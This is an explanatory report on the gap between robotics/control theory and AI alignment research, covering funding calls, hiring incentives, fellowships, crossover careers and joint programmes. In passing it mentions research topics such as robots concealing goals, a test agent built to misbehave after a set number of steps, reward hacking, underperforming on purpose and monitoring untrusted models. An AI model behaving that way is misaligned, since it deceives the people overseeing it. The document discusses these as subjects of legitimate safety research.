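Research on a robot run by a language model could easily satisfy the rule. For example, in spring 2025 a doctoral student in control theory could have sent Open Philanthropy a 300-word description of a project to test whether the model inside a robot conceals a goal. The same funder, under its new name, helped pay for Robey and colleagues' work on robots run by foundation models. The rule mainly excludes older kinds of robots, whose controllers contain no language model, and the control theory that engineers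 developed for them.

The UK scheme has a broader stated scope. AISI's *Our priority research areas* says that a project should help stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, or help design systems that don't attempt such actions. It invites researchers from any field who see a connection to these aims. But My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for grant applicants, names eleven priority areas, and neither robotics nor control theory is among them.

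AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* area is mostly about whether a language model can exploit errors in its reward, underperform on purpose or behave well only during training. The title might also attract a control engineer, because roboticists often use reinforcement learning to teach machines to move, and a "guarantee" in robotics might mean that the machine never leaves a safe set of states. A roboticist could contribute to some of the research in this area. For example, one suggested project is to build an agent that starts misbehaving only after a set number of steps, and that agent could operate in a maze.

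The successful projects come from a wide range of fields, so an unfamiliar background doesn't rule applicants out. AISI's three featured examples include one by economists on designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and one led by Stanford researchers on making the results of training more predictable. But the economists were proposing to apply their methods to alignment, not asking an alignment fund to support economics.

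### How many grants involve robots?

Schmidt Sciences lists 47 featured projects. A rough way to count the robotics projects is to search the titles for "robot", "embodied" or "physical", and one title matches. That project, "INSPECT: Inference-time Safety for Physically Embodied Chain-of-Thought in Robotics", concerns robots that reason in words before they act, so it would probably also satisfy Open Philanthropy's language-model rule.

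That is about 2%, but titles don't reliably show what a project is about. Only eight of the 47 titles contain "language model", "LLM" or "LM", although many of the other projects are clearly about language models. A robotics project could be just as hard to recognise from its title. The list may also leave out some grants.

Methods from control and engineering are a little more common than robots. One project tests language models with adaptive stress testing, a technique that engineers developed to find failures in aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Another applies dynamic games, a branch of mathematics that control theorists have long used to model several decision-makers who keep reacting to each other.

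The agenda behind the 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), fits this pattern. It compares misalignment with several older problems, including the one control theorists face when they design for uncertainty, and says that progress will probably require insights from other fields. It treats control theory as a source of ideas, but the systems it proposes to study are frontier AI models and groups of AI agents.

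A British grant scheme separate from the Alignment Project provides a clearer exception. AISI funded King's College London, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics to work on safe "cyber-physical systems", in which software controls physical equipment. However, the project is about training the workforce.

### Why funders prefer language models

Alignment funders favor work on language models over robotics mainly because they expect it to address the greatest danger. In Open Philanthropy's scenarios, AI systems gain power by doing office work, running businesses and advising governments, none of which requires a body. If that is right, safety research on language-model agents reduces risk more per dollar than research on robot arms.

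Open Philanthropy also distinguishes between competent and incompetent failures. In its research area on inputs that make models misbehave, applicants had to study cases where a model skilfully pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. Confusion and mistakes did not qualify, because Open Philanthropy expects developers to fix them as they make their models more capable. Most failures that robotics safety researchers worry about, such as a drone misjudging its distance from a tree, would count as incompetent. The Physical AI Safety Institute, which does seek funding for work on robots, ignores ordinary failures for much the same reason.

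The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners similarly ask applicants whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. An applicant proposing to study collisions would find it hard to answer yes, because a company selling household robots has an obvious interest in preventing them. An applicant proposing to study robots that conceal their aims might have a stronger case.

Speed and cost probably matter too, although the funders say less about them. Open Philanthropy prefers thorough experiments on today's language models to mathematics where either could answer a question. It also offered faster decisions on some grants for research expenses such as access to AI models. AISI wants ways to use small models to study how to supervise very capable AI, so that research can go faster. A researcher can run thousands of conversations with a language model overnight, while Liu and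 colleagues had to set up a room with motion-capture cameras for three flights.

The remaining reason is the evaluators' own expertise, which has little to do with risk. Open Philanthropy said that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant to be the objectively best ones. That is sensible, since a funder who can't judge a proposal may waste money on it. But if the evaluators come from alignment research, they will be most comfortable funding the kind of alignment research they already know.

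### A choice of priorities or a barrier?

A defender of these funders could say that setting priorities doesn't amount to putting up a barrier. Philanthropists don't owe anyone funding, and roboticists already have DARPA and NSF as funders. Coefficient Giving has funded some robot research and, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, funded safety research jointly with NSF. It was also willing to consider proposals outside its 21 areas, though it gave priority to those within them.

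This reply is largely right about the philanthropists' intentions but less convincing about the effect on a researcher. A control engineer choosing next year's project can see that studying language models opens up several sources of money and that studying drone filters does not, which is an incentive to choose language models whatever the philanthropists' reasons.

Whether the incentive is a mistake depends on the risks. If misaligned language models are much more dangerous than misaligned robots, the funders are steering people towards the more important subject, and the lack of robotics grants reflects a difference in subject matter. If robots built on the same models will soon pose the same dangers, the funders may be overlooking important work because their evaluators don't know robotics. Rejected proposals would help to show which is happening, but the funders don't publish them. A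 strong proposal about deception in robots, rejected because nobody could judge it, would be good evidence of a barrier.

### Could an alignment grant support a robotics group?

A small university group in the United States might cost about $600,000 a year to run. That assumes four doctoral students at $90,000 each (including tuition), an engineer at $140,000, and $100,000 for robots, repairs and other equipment. These are round numbers for illustration, not survey figures.

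The average Alignment Project grant is about $600,000, enough to support this group for a year. An Open Philanthropy grant of $5 million could in principle support it for more than eight years. Doubling the equipment budget would raise the annual cost by only a sixth, because most of the money goes on people, whom an alignment group also has to pay. ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that its Alignment Project grant will support five full-time researchers for two years to study whether AI models can detect when they are being tested.

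Time is a bigger problem than grant size. A doctorate often takes about five years, and Assured Autonomy and ANSR each ran for about four. The Alignment Project's default is one year, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects AISI funds directly. Under the original timetable, work would start within two weeks of signing the funding agreement. At a webinar, one applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit researchers. A robotics group might also need time to order a robot and get it working.

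Schmidt Sciences funds projects for up to three years, but it usually pays one year at a time and bases later funding on progress. It can pay further ahead when a university needs the full sum to hire a postdoctoral researcher. Applicants to the multi-agent call it manages can also budget for large scientific equipment, so the rules do not exclude buying a robot.

Limits on overheads are another difficulty. Open Philanthropy caps them at 10% of a project's direct costs, and Schmidt Sciences at 10% of the whole award. US research universities often charge federal agencies 50% or more to cover buildings, administration and shared facilities. On $1 million of direct costs, a 50% rate brings in $500,000, while either funder's cap allows only about $100,000. Alignment researchers at universities face the same caps, but a robotics group that needs a flying arena and a workshop probably depends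 more on what overheads pay for. As a partial solution, Open Philanthropy offered to treat the grant as a gift if the university waives overheads on gifts.

A robotics group could therefore use an alignment grant to add a project to an existing laboratory, but it would be much harder to build a laboratory with one. A group that missed the Alignment Project's September 2025 deadline also can't count on another chance soon. AISI first said a second round would open in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

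## What do hiring and promotion reward on each side?

A one-year alignment grant ends long before most doctoral students graduate. After graduating, a control or robotics student who wants to stay in research usually applies to university departments, national laboratories, or companies that make cars and robots. An alignment researcher more often spends a few months on a fellowship and then joins an AI company, a government institute, or a nonprofit.

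### Becoming a professor of control or robotics

In December 2025 the University of Texas at Austin advertised for an assistant professor of robotics in its mechanical engineering department. The advertisement, reproduced in World Wide's *Control Techniques*, invited candidates from all areas of the field, "with emphasis on novel hardware and control techniques". The new professor would run a research programme, teach and supervise students. The university named no conferences and set no minimum number of papers.

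Someone who had worked only on language models would struggle to fit that emphasis. A control engineer who had also written a few alignment papers could apply, but would compete with people who had spent their whole doctorate on control.

CDC holds a poster session where people seeking faculty jobs can meet potential employers. In 2023 it ran for two hours on a Wednesday evening. For 2026, IEEE CDC's *Meet the Faculty Candidates Poster Session* advises presenters to bring copies of their CVs and to discuss motivation and strategy, leaving out detailed mathematics unless asked. This is good advice for candidates whose work is unfamiliar, but the visitors are mostly looking for control researchers.

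Robotics has a more selective equivalent in RSS Pioneers, a workshop for students close to graduation and researchers who finished recently. Applicants to the 2026 workshop wrote a two-page research statement, which was reviewed by outside professors and by other applicants who didn't know who had written it. Reviewers gave equal weight to five criteria, including how well the applicant placed the work within the field and how coherent their past and future research was. To do well on those two, a student with three papers on drones and three on deceptive chatbots would need to explain convincingly how the topics fit together. But the organisers also considered the intellectual diversity of the group, so an unusual record could help.

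New professors then compete for early-career awards. The best known in the United States is NSF's CAREER award, which pays for about five years of research. At least one of these awards uses vocabulary close to that of alignment research. NSF's *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control* describes a $500,000 grant for research on autonomous systems that work around people, including how to infer and reduce the risks people perceive. This suggests that a young control researcher can win a prestigious award for work beyond collision avoidance, although the grant is not for research on hidden goals.

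Tenure, the permanent post that a US assistant professor usually seeks after about six years, depends heavily on letters from senior professors elsewhere. Departments normally ask people who know the candidate's field, so if a candidate works in two fields, each letter-writer may be able to judge only half the record. This seems to be a disadvantage, but the letters are confidential and nobody appears to have measured the effect on people who combine control and alignment.

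Many control students never apply for academic jobs. MECC 2026, a control conference in October, scheduled a panel on careers after a doctorate with four academics (one of whom also runs a company called General Autonomy), a researcher from General Motors and one from Sandia National Laboratories. Nobody on the panel came from an AI company or an alignment organisation. Robot and vehicle companies do hire for some related skills. For example, Thomas Tian worked on driving models at Waymo during a Berkeley doctorate, including training them to match people's preferences, and now works on "safe alignment between embodied agents and humans" at NVIDIA (NVIDIA, *Thomas Tian*).

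### Which papers count in a ranking?

University departments also care about their own standing. CSRankings, a website run by Emery Berger, ranks them by how many papers their professors publish at selected conferences. Its current robotics list has only ICRA, IROS and RSS. CoRL, CDC and L4DC are missing, and there is no category for control theory.

According to CSRankings' *FAQ*, most categories follow the special interest groups of the ACM, the main computing society. A research area qualifies only if at least 50 leading US research universities have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. The site chooses conferences after consulting professors, and conferences in the same area must be roughly equal in submissions, selectivity and impact. CoRL might be absent because it is far smaller than ICRA, but RSS is also small and is listed.

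AI safety has no category of its own either, but this hurts alignment researchers less because NeurIPS and ICML count under machine learning. A professor therefore earns credit for an alignment paper at NeurIPS but none for a safety filter paper at CDC. This difference arises more because the ranking leaves out control than because it separates robotics from alignment.

CSRankings doesn't count workshop papers, forum posts, journal articles or anything shorter than six pages. Häon asked for four-page papers for the Physical AI Safety Institute's workshop, so those papers would be excluded for both their length and their venue.

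Each professor gets 1/N of the credit for a paper with N authors. To compare departments across several areas, the site adds one to the department's credits in each area and takes the geometric mean:

average = [(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (cₙ + 1)]^(1/n)

Here c₁ is the department's credit in the first area, and n is the number of areas. A department with 19 credits in robotics and 99 in machine learning has an average of √(20 × 100), or about 44.7, over those two areas. One more credit in machine learning raises the average to 44.9, but one more in robotics raises it to 45.8. So a department strong in machine learning gains more by hiring a roboticist, provided the roboticist publishes at one of the three listed conferences.

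Individual departments can use broader lists. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, revised in April 2026, marks the conferences that CSRankings includes and adds many others. It lists CoRL, the journal *Science Robotics* and the main conference on human-robot interaction, but not CDC, L4DC, *Automatica*, the *Alignment Journal* or any forum. However, this is a computer science list, and many control researchers work in electrical, mechanical or aerospace engineering, where CDC is familiar.

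How much these lists affect careers is uncertain. *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a critical blog post, argues that people shape their publications to improve ranking statistics, but its evidence is anecdotal. It mentions people the blogger knew who had moved across the country over a two-point difference in another ranking. According to CSRankings, its main audience is prospective graduate students, not hiring committees. Fournier-Viger, in *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*, writes that the site is centred on the United States and ignores journals, which matter more than conferences in several countries.

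### From a fellowship to an alignment job

The MATS fellowship, the best-known way into alignment research, takes weeks instead of years. The autumn 2026 fellowship ran from 28 September to 4 December and offered fellows $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and over 80% of those who apply get one, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*.

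MATS has trained more than 527 people since late 2021. It reports on its website that 80% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though it specified in a call for applicants that this figure covers people who finished before 2025. Another 10% of that group have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Employers of alumni include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AISI and many small nonprofits.

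In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS tabulated answers from 106 alumni by cohort. Across cohorts, about 64% reported a publication after the programme, and 33% reported a paper at a top conference. Both figures may be low because recent fellows had had little time to publish and the analysis counted missing answers as "no". Even so, many people evidently enter the field without the long list of archival papers that a professor would expect.

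The survey's employment figures are hard to trust. They show all 18 respondents from the latest cohort working at a leading AI company and 94% of them at an AI safety organisation, while the written summary gives 50–80% or more for safety organisations across cohorts. Answering was also voluntary, and people with good jobs were probably more likely to respond.

AI companies run similar programmes, which serve partly to assess candidates for full-time jobs. Anthropic advertised for fellows to start in May and July 2026, and reported that over 80% of its first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had later joined the company full-time. One job board lists "3+ years" of experience as a requirement for the fellowship, though this may be the board's own label.

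Forum posts can help too. MATS introduces Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, partly by citing his interpretability posts on LessWrong. Another former fellow, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, had "no academic background" and later evaluated GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for the testing organisation METR. These cases are not typical, since MATS chose them to advertise its programme, and Hobbhahn also had doctoral training in machine learning. Still, a tenured professor of control would almost certainly need an academic background.

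### How MATS scores a control engineer

The alignment market is quick, but it isn't open to everyone. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and about 120 received offers. For applicants to its empirical track, MATS calculated a score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Mathematics, often a control engineer's greatest strength, therefore accounts for only 7% of the total, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering.

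MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. A control engineer with a research score of 80 out of 100 would get 40 points toward the final score if their experience counted as direct, but only 24 if it counted as distant. That 16-point difference is more than the engineer could earn from perfect soft skills.

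This is unusually clear evidence of a penalty for coming from another field, though the policy is reasonable for a ten- or twelve-week programme, which has little time to teach newcomers the basics. The policy covers only one stage of the process. The top 600 or so empirical applicants then applied to particular mentors, who could rank a control theorist highly if they wanted one. MATS also has a separate theory track.

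### Six papers, split evenly

Suppose three doctoral students can each finish six papers before graduating. The first writes only about control and robotics, and publishes two papers each at ICRA, CDC and L4DC. The second writes only about alignment, and publishes two papers at NeurIPS, two at non-archival workshops and two as forum posts. The third splits the work evenly between the two areas, and publishes one paper in each of these six venues.

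| What a committee would see | Control and robotics only | Even split | Alignment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on control or robotics | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Papers on alignment | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Archival papers | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Papers at conferences on the CSRankings list | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A computer science department that looked only at CSRankings would see no difference between these students. Assuming three authors per paper, each student would earn the department two-thirds of a credit if hired as a professor.

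A search committee for a control position would count three relevant papers for the student who split the work and six for the specialist. The committee might admire the NeurIPS paper, but would probably need someone to explain why it matters. It would likely treat the forum post as a hobby.

The same CV would be stronger in an application to an alignment fellowship. MATS would probably consider the student's experience directly relevant to a project on language models, and three pieces of alignment work in different formats are plenty for someone at that stage. The alignment specialist still has a stronger record, but the gap matters less because many fellows start with few publications.

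The even split therefore mainly hurts a student who wants to become a control professor. That student would do better with five control papers and one alignment paper, which might be enough to move them from "distant" to "adjacent" or "direct" in MATS's scoring. Such incentives discourage a real commitment to both fields, though they allow a side project.

If the three alignment papers were about robots run by language models, a robotics committee might count all six papers as relevant, but the student would then need access to a robot.

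### Robots cost more to start with

The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that someone can often begin safety research on language models with paid access to a model and a consumer graphics card. It says few university groups have the robot, simulator and computing power usually needed for research on robot foundation models, and those that do mostly work on making robots more capable.

The total cost per person may not differ much, however. MATS gives each fellow about $20,000 of computing for ten weeks. In the illustrative robotics group described earlier, four doctoral students shared $100,000 a year of equipment, or $25,000 each. They also shared an engineer, which added $35,000 each.

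The bigger difference is that a beginner can buy a few dollars' worth of access to a language model but cannot buy access to a robotics laboratory in such small amounts. A student who belongs to a laboratory can use its robots for free. An independent alignment researcher has to find a laboratory willing to share, or rely on simulation and accept that some robotics reviewers will want more than simulated results.

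Even well-funded teams can be short of robot time. Irpan, a research scientist on Google's robotics team in 2023, described much of the work there as getting the most out of limited time on real robots and finding data that didn't depend on them. If robot time was scarce at Google, it will be scarcer for a visitor to a university laboratory.

This makes it easier to move from robotics to alignment than the other way. A roboticist can test an idea on a language model at home over a weekend.

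### Four people who crossed

Anca Dragan came to alignment from robotics. She earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*, and then joined Berkeley. As an assistant professor, she ran a human-robot interaction laboratory and helped lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley, according to *Anca Dragan*, an early biography on the L4DC website. She had already won a CAREER award.

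Dragan could take up alignment work without accepting the field's usual view of the future. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, she was "highly skeptical" that general AI would soon follow from current progress, but worried about the side effects of badly designed systems. Her research already involved working out what a person wants from a robot, so learning human values was a small step.

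Dragan was already an associate professor, usually a tenured rank, when she went to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and she took leave from Berkeley instead of resigning. A doctoral student or new professor usually cannot change jobs without giving up their academic post.

Jaime Fernández Fisac began even further from alignment, with a master's degree in aeronautics. He then took a doctorate at Berkeley and worked on self-driving cars at Waymo before becoming an assistant professor at Princeton. He now lists human–AI safety, including preventing harm in conversations with AI, alongside two areas of robot safety. He still works in robotics, where he runs a robot safety laboratory and co-founded a delivery-robot company in 2023.

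He also helped create a venue for the combined work, as programme co-chair of IASEAI's first peer-reviewed conference in 2026. An established researcher can do this, but a student has to publish in venues that already exist.

Andrea Bajcsy moved between robotics safety and alignment earliest, though arguably she never had to switch fields. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, she had two supervisors, Dragan and the control theorist Claire Tomlin, according to MIT's *Andrea Bajcsy*. She finished in 2022 and became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she describes her work as including safe robots and "aligning AI models with hard-to-specify end-user values".

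Funders on both sides have rewarded Andrea Bajcsy for working across the two fields. In May 2025 she won a CAREER award for a five-year project on robot safety "beyond collision-avoidance", as Lindahl (2025) reported for her university, and in September she won a DARPA award for young professors. Schmidt Sciences also lists her as the holder of an AI safety grant (*Andrea Bajcsy*). Her record suggests that working across the two fields doesn't always damage an early career, but she started with a supervisor in each community, which few students have.

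People who moved from alignment to robotics are harder to find. Alexander Robey is the nearest example, though an imperfect one. He finished a doctoral thesis at Penn in 2024 on making deep learning resist attack, then became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon and a consultant to the AI safety company Gray Swan. He was first author of the April 2026 *Science Robotics* paper on robots run by foundation models.

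However, he had been a member of Penn's robotics laboratory as a student, and the control researcher George Pappas was one of his supervisors. His two doctoral supervisors and his postdoctoral supervisor are all co-authors of the paper. He therefore already had access to roboticists, and presumably to their robots.

### Where the failures would be

Others have moved from robotics towards AI safety. According to Andi Peng's website, Peng spent two weeks at an AI safety research centre in February 2024, presented work on human-robot interaction in March and joined Anthropic in May. Daniel Tan (dtch1997) spent a year building robots at a startup in Singapore and is now doing a doctorate in AI safety in London. Both moved early in their careers, when they had less to lose.

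Several of these researchers spent time at Berkeley. Dragan taught there, and Fernández Fisac, Bajcsy and Bear Häon trained there. Häon, a founder of the Physical AI Safety Institute, did master's research in Tomlin's laboratory that introduced a way to look inside robot foundation models. Häon credits support from DARPA's ANSR programme, NSF and the US Navy, so public robotics money paid for some research of the kind the institute says is neglected. Berkeley may recur because it has both a strong control group and an alignment centre, which may make it easier to find a second supervisor, or because it is a very large university. There are too few careers here to tell which explanation is right.

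These histories come from successful people's own websites, so they would leave out someone who worked on both subjects, failed to get a faculty job and moved to another field. They would also leave out a control engineer whose MATS application fell short because of the 0.60 multiplier. MATS could partly fill this gap by reporting how many of its 2,200 applicants came from control or robotics and how far they got.

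In the blog post *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024), who left robotics, recalls a conversation with an unnamed researcher who would not leave because "capitalism rewards specialization" and because robotics gave him an advantage that he would lose in machine learning more generally. Irpan thought this was a sensible argument and was drawn to it, but switched anyway, expecting other fields to run into the problems roboticists already knew and hoping to use some of that experience while catching up.

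## What happened when funders and organisers tried to join the two?

Irpan changed fields without help from any programme set up to link them, but several funders and organisers have tried to make such moves easier. In February 2023 NSF announced plans to spend $20 million over two years on the safety of systems that learn from data. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation closely tied to Open Philanthropy. If money kept the communities apart, this programme should have brought them closer.

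### NSF's programme on systems that learn

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers, a quarter of the planned budget for NSF's call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over at most four. The call set no special limit on overheads, which Open Philanthropy's own calls capped at 10%. A robotics group therefore avoided two of the main drawbacks of an ordinary alignment grant.

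NSF's wording also covered alignment research. Its examples of bad behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is what the maze agent does when it heads for the corner instead of the coin. NSF also invited ways of inspecting a trained model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss, so the maze monitor's builder could have applied.

However, NSF required every applicant to state exactly what "safe" meant for the system, list the assumptions about its surroundings and explain how to establish that it was safe. Control engineers do this routinely. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which ruled out much of the work on getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

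NSF made its first 11 awards later that year, worth $10.9 million in total, or just under $1 million each on average. The table sorts them by main subject, using NSF's short summaries and, for one Penn project, the field its leaders work in.

| Main subject | Projects | Lead universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other controlled systems | 7 | Princeton, Virginia Tech, Penn (two), Illinois, Virginia, Nebraska–Lincoln |
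| General learning methods | 2 | Wisconsin–Madison, Michigan |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard, UCLA |

The leaders of the first group were mostly established engineers. Penn's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, announced that one of the university's awards went to Nikolai Matni and George Pappas. Naira Hovakimyan of mechanical engineering led the Illinois project on autonomous systems that adapt safely to unexpected changes, Tucker reported for the university.

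The two generative AI projects were the closest to alignment. Harvard's was about mathematically justified checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. The summary of UCLA's project is the only one of the 11 to mention aligning AI with human values.

The second round was also mixed. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists two projects that began in October 2024. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who leads the Georgia Tech part of one, is an associate editor of *Automatica* and *Transactions on Automatic Control*. Vamvoudakis received $400,000, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue, who leads the other, comes from software engineering and tests self-driving cars in near-collisions.

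A third award, of $800,000, went to two machine-learning researchers at Illinois, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes "alignment safety" as one of their three aims. By this they mean keeping a language model's answers in line with the user's objectives, above all by avoiding false or misleading statements. An alignment researcher looking for hidden goals would consider that only a small part of the problem.

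### Who came to the grantees' meeting?

NSF's call promised to "create a community of researchers", and the programme's grantees met at Penn on 26 February 2025. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the programme's investigators had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (the mathematical verification of software and hardware). The organisers saw this as a limitation, so they invited researchers in machine-learning theory and natural language processing.

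The report names 82 people, nearly all from universities or NSF. One was from IBM and one from the software company Galois. Nobody is listed under OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or an alignment nonprofit. The list may be incomplete, because it omits Alexander Robey, who had a poster on the programme.

The agenda for the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by grantees. Only Sandhya Saisubramanian's talk, on aligning an agent's norms with those of people, has a form of "align" in its title. Daniel Brown's talk, on guarantees for systems that learn their own reward, was also close to alignment research.

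The discussions covered more than the titles suggest. One group concluded that a model should count as unsafe if it gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons. By that standard, the maze agent is unsafe even while the coin stays in the corner. Another group discussed attacks on language models, which NSF had excluded from the original call.

With NSF's money, control researchers therefore began working on learned systems, but few people from alignment organisations joined them. Eligibility may be part of the reason, since the call was for US institutions and most natural applicants were professors. Nonprofit research laboratories could apply too, though all the first awards went to universities or their research institutes. NSF hasn't published the rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether alignment researchers were rejected or never applied.

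Nobody seems to have checked where the programme's papers were published or whether alignment authors cite them, so its influence could be greater than the guest list suggests. NSF had planned only two rounds, so the "Archived" status now shown on its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page doesn't mean the programme failed.

### ARIA changes direction

The British research agency ARIA put people worried about very capable AI in charge of a programme based on mathematical proof. The programme, *Safeguarded AI*, has a budget of £59 million and started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer.

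The original aim was to show that powerful AI can do valuable work behind a verifiable "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that nobody should deploy it any other way. Like the drone's safety filter, the gatekeeper sits between a capable system and the world and lets through only what meets a stated requirement.

The drone's requirement was a distance. A power grid or a clinical trial needs something more general, and Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, suggests limiting the risk of harm relative to doing nothing. A simple version is:

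P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

Suppose a grid has a 0.10% chance of failing this week if the AI leaves it alone, and ε is 0.01 percentage points. The AI may act only if doing so keeps the chance of failure at or below 0.11%. Somebody still has to define harm and model the grid well enough to estimate both probabilities.

The evidence that a system meets such a requirement is called a certificate. Ammann's list of certificates includes control barrier functions, the tool that kept the drone away from obstacles. A neural network can also learn a certificate when nobody can write one by hand. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so a small trusted program can verify a certificate that a large untrusted program has found.

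A related paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), cites both ARIA's first plan and an ICRA 2019 paper on rulebooks for automated behaviour, so people on this side of alignment research read at least some robotics proceedings.

ARIA originally divided the programme into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning that would use those tools, and applications in "cyber-physical" settings. The applications were the most obvious part for a control engineer to join, although ARIA used "cyber-physical" broadly. One team, led from the start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

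The plan then changed repeatedly. ARIA (2025) invited applications for the second phase of the machine-learning part until 1 October 2025. It changed its plans late that year and now describes that part as cancelled. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. It later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications and shifted the applications work to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

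Ammann says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason involves friction between control engineers and alignment researchers, but the cancelled call was the one that would have paid more of them to work together on physical systems.

In the call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA instead asked teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them. Power grids and other physical systems could still be later applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the teams as experts in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and "sociotechnical integration", with no mention of control. In December 2026 ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page still listed the programme as open, under a new heading, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The programme is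 due to end in late 2027.

### York's invitation

Ward's 2020 appeal cost almost nothing by comparison. It came from people connected with York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which publishes practical guidance on subjects such as hazard analysis for robots that work beside people.

Writing for the University of York, Ward proposed using a map of AI safety from DeepMind researchers to show each group where the other's work fitted. In the map, "specification" means giving a system the right goal, "robustness" means coping with disturbances, and "assurance" means monitoring and controlling the system while it operates. Ward also pointed to a talk in which Aryeh Englander at Johns Hopkins called for more collaboration between the two groups.

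The post could help only readers who didn't know the other community existed. It offered no grants or places to publish, and no joint project seems to have resulted from it.

### Three workshops in a year

Organisers then tried to give the two fields a place to meet. They held or announced three workshops on the safety of robots and other physical AI between November 2025 and November 2026.

| Workshop | Place and date | Speakers named | Papers |
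|---|---|---|---|
| E-SARS | NeurIPS, Mexico City, November 2025 | 6 | 5 talks and 6 posters |
| Safe Physical AI | IJCAI, Bremen, August 2026 | 4 | Room for 16 short papers and 20–24 posters |
| Science of Physical AI Safety | Advertised for CoRL, Austin, November 2026 | 4 | No public count found |

The Workshop on Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems (E-SARS) brought robot safety to a machine-learning conference, but most of the people it brought specialised in automated driving and software testing. Four of the six invited talks were explicitly about driving, including one by a release manager at Audi. Sergey Levine, of Berkeley and the robot company Physical Intelligence, spoke about robot foundation models. None of the 14 programme committee members listed an affiliation with an alignment organisation.

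One poster did address a standard alignment problem, detecting "reward hacking", where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. But the alignment researchers most likely to be interested were elsewhere, since E-SARS took place in Mexico City on 30 November and FAR.AI's workshop opened in San Diego the next day.

The Bremen workshop, a two-day event hosted by the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), drew on a wider group. Its six organisers included roboticists, a specialist in military ethics and Robey. Pappas and Andrea Bajcsy were among the invited speakers. The 17-member programme committee had one person from Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, along with several lawyers and ethicists. The workshop's topics included safety mechanisms from control theory and ways to monitor "untrusted models", a phrase from alignment research.

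The rules suited people trying out a new subject. The organisers accepted work already published elsewhere, and a newcomer could submit a single page and ask for a mentor. Each four-page paper got seven minutes for presentation and seven for discussion. The paper counts in the table come from a preliminary timetable, so the organisers may have accepted fewer.

For the Austin workshop, Häon announced a line-up that covered both fields more evenly. Bajcsy was to speak again, along with Marco Pavone of Stanford and NVIDIA, Vikas Sindhwani, who leads robot safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Thomas Fel, from Harvard and the interpretability company Goodfire. The call for papers invited interpretability work, attempts to carry over the guarantees of classical control, negative results and position papers. However, the workshop was not on CoRL's official list of workshops.

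### The Physical AI Safety Institute

The Austin workshop was the first public project of the Physical AI Safety Institute. The institute thinks that progress requires people who understand robotics, foundation model alignment and safety engineering, and that few laboratories have expertise in all three. It plans to train such people rather than hire a research team. It reasons that five good researchers it hired would probably have done good work elsewhere, while a fellowship could train thirty people a year and send them to companies and universities.

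The planned 12-week fellowship resembles MATS and would provide a stipend, computing, mentors and access to physical robots. Applicants need a strong background in robotics or machine learning but no earlier safety research, so a control engineer who would lose points at MATS for "distant" experience might do well here.

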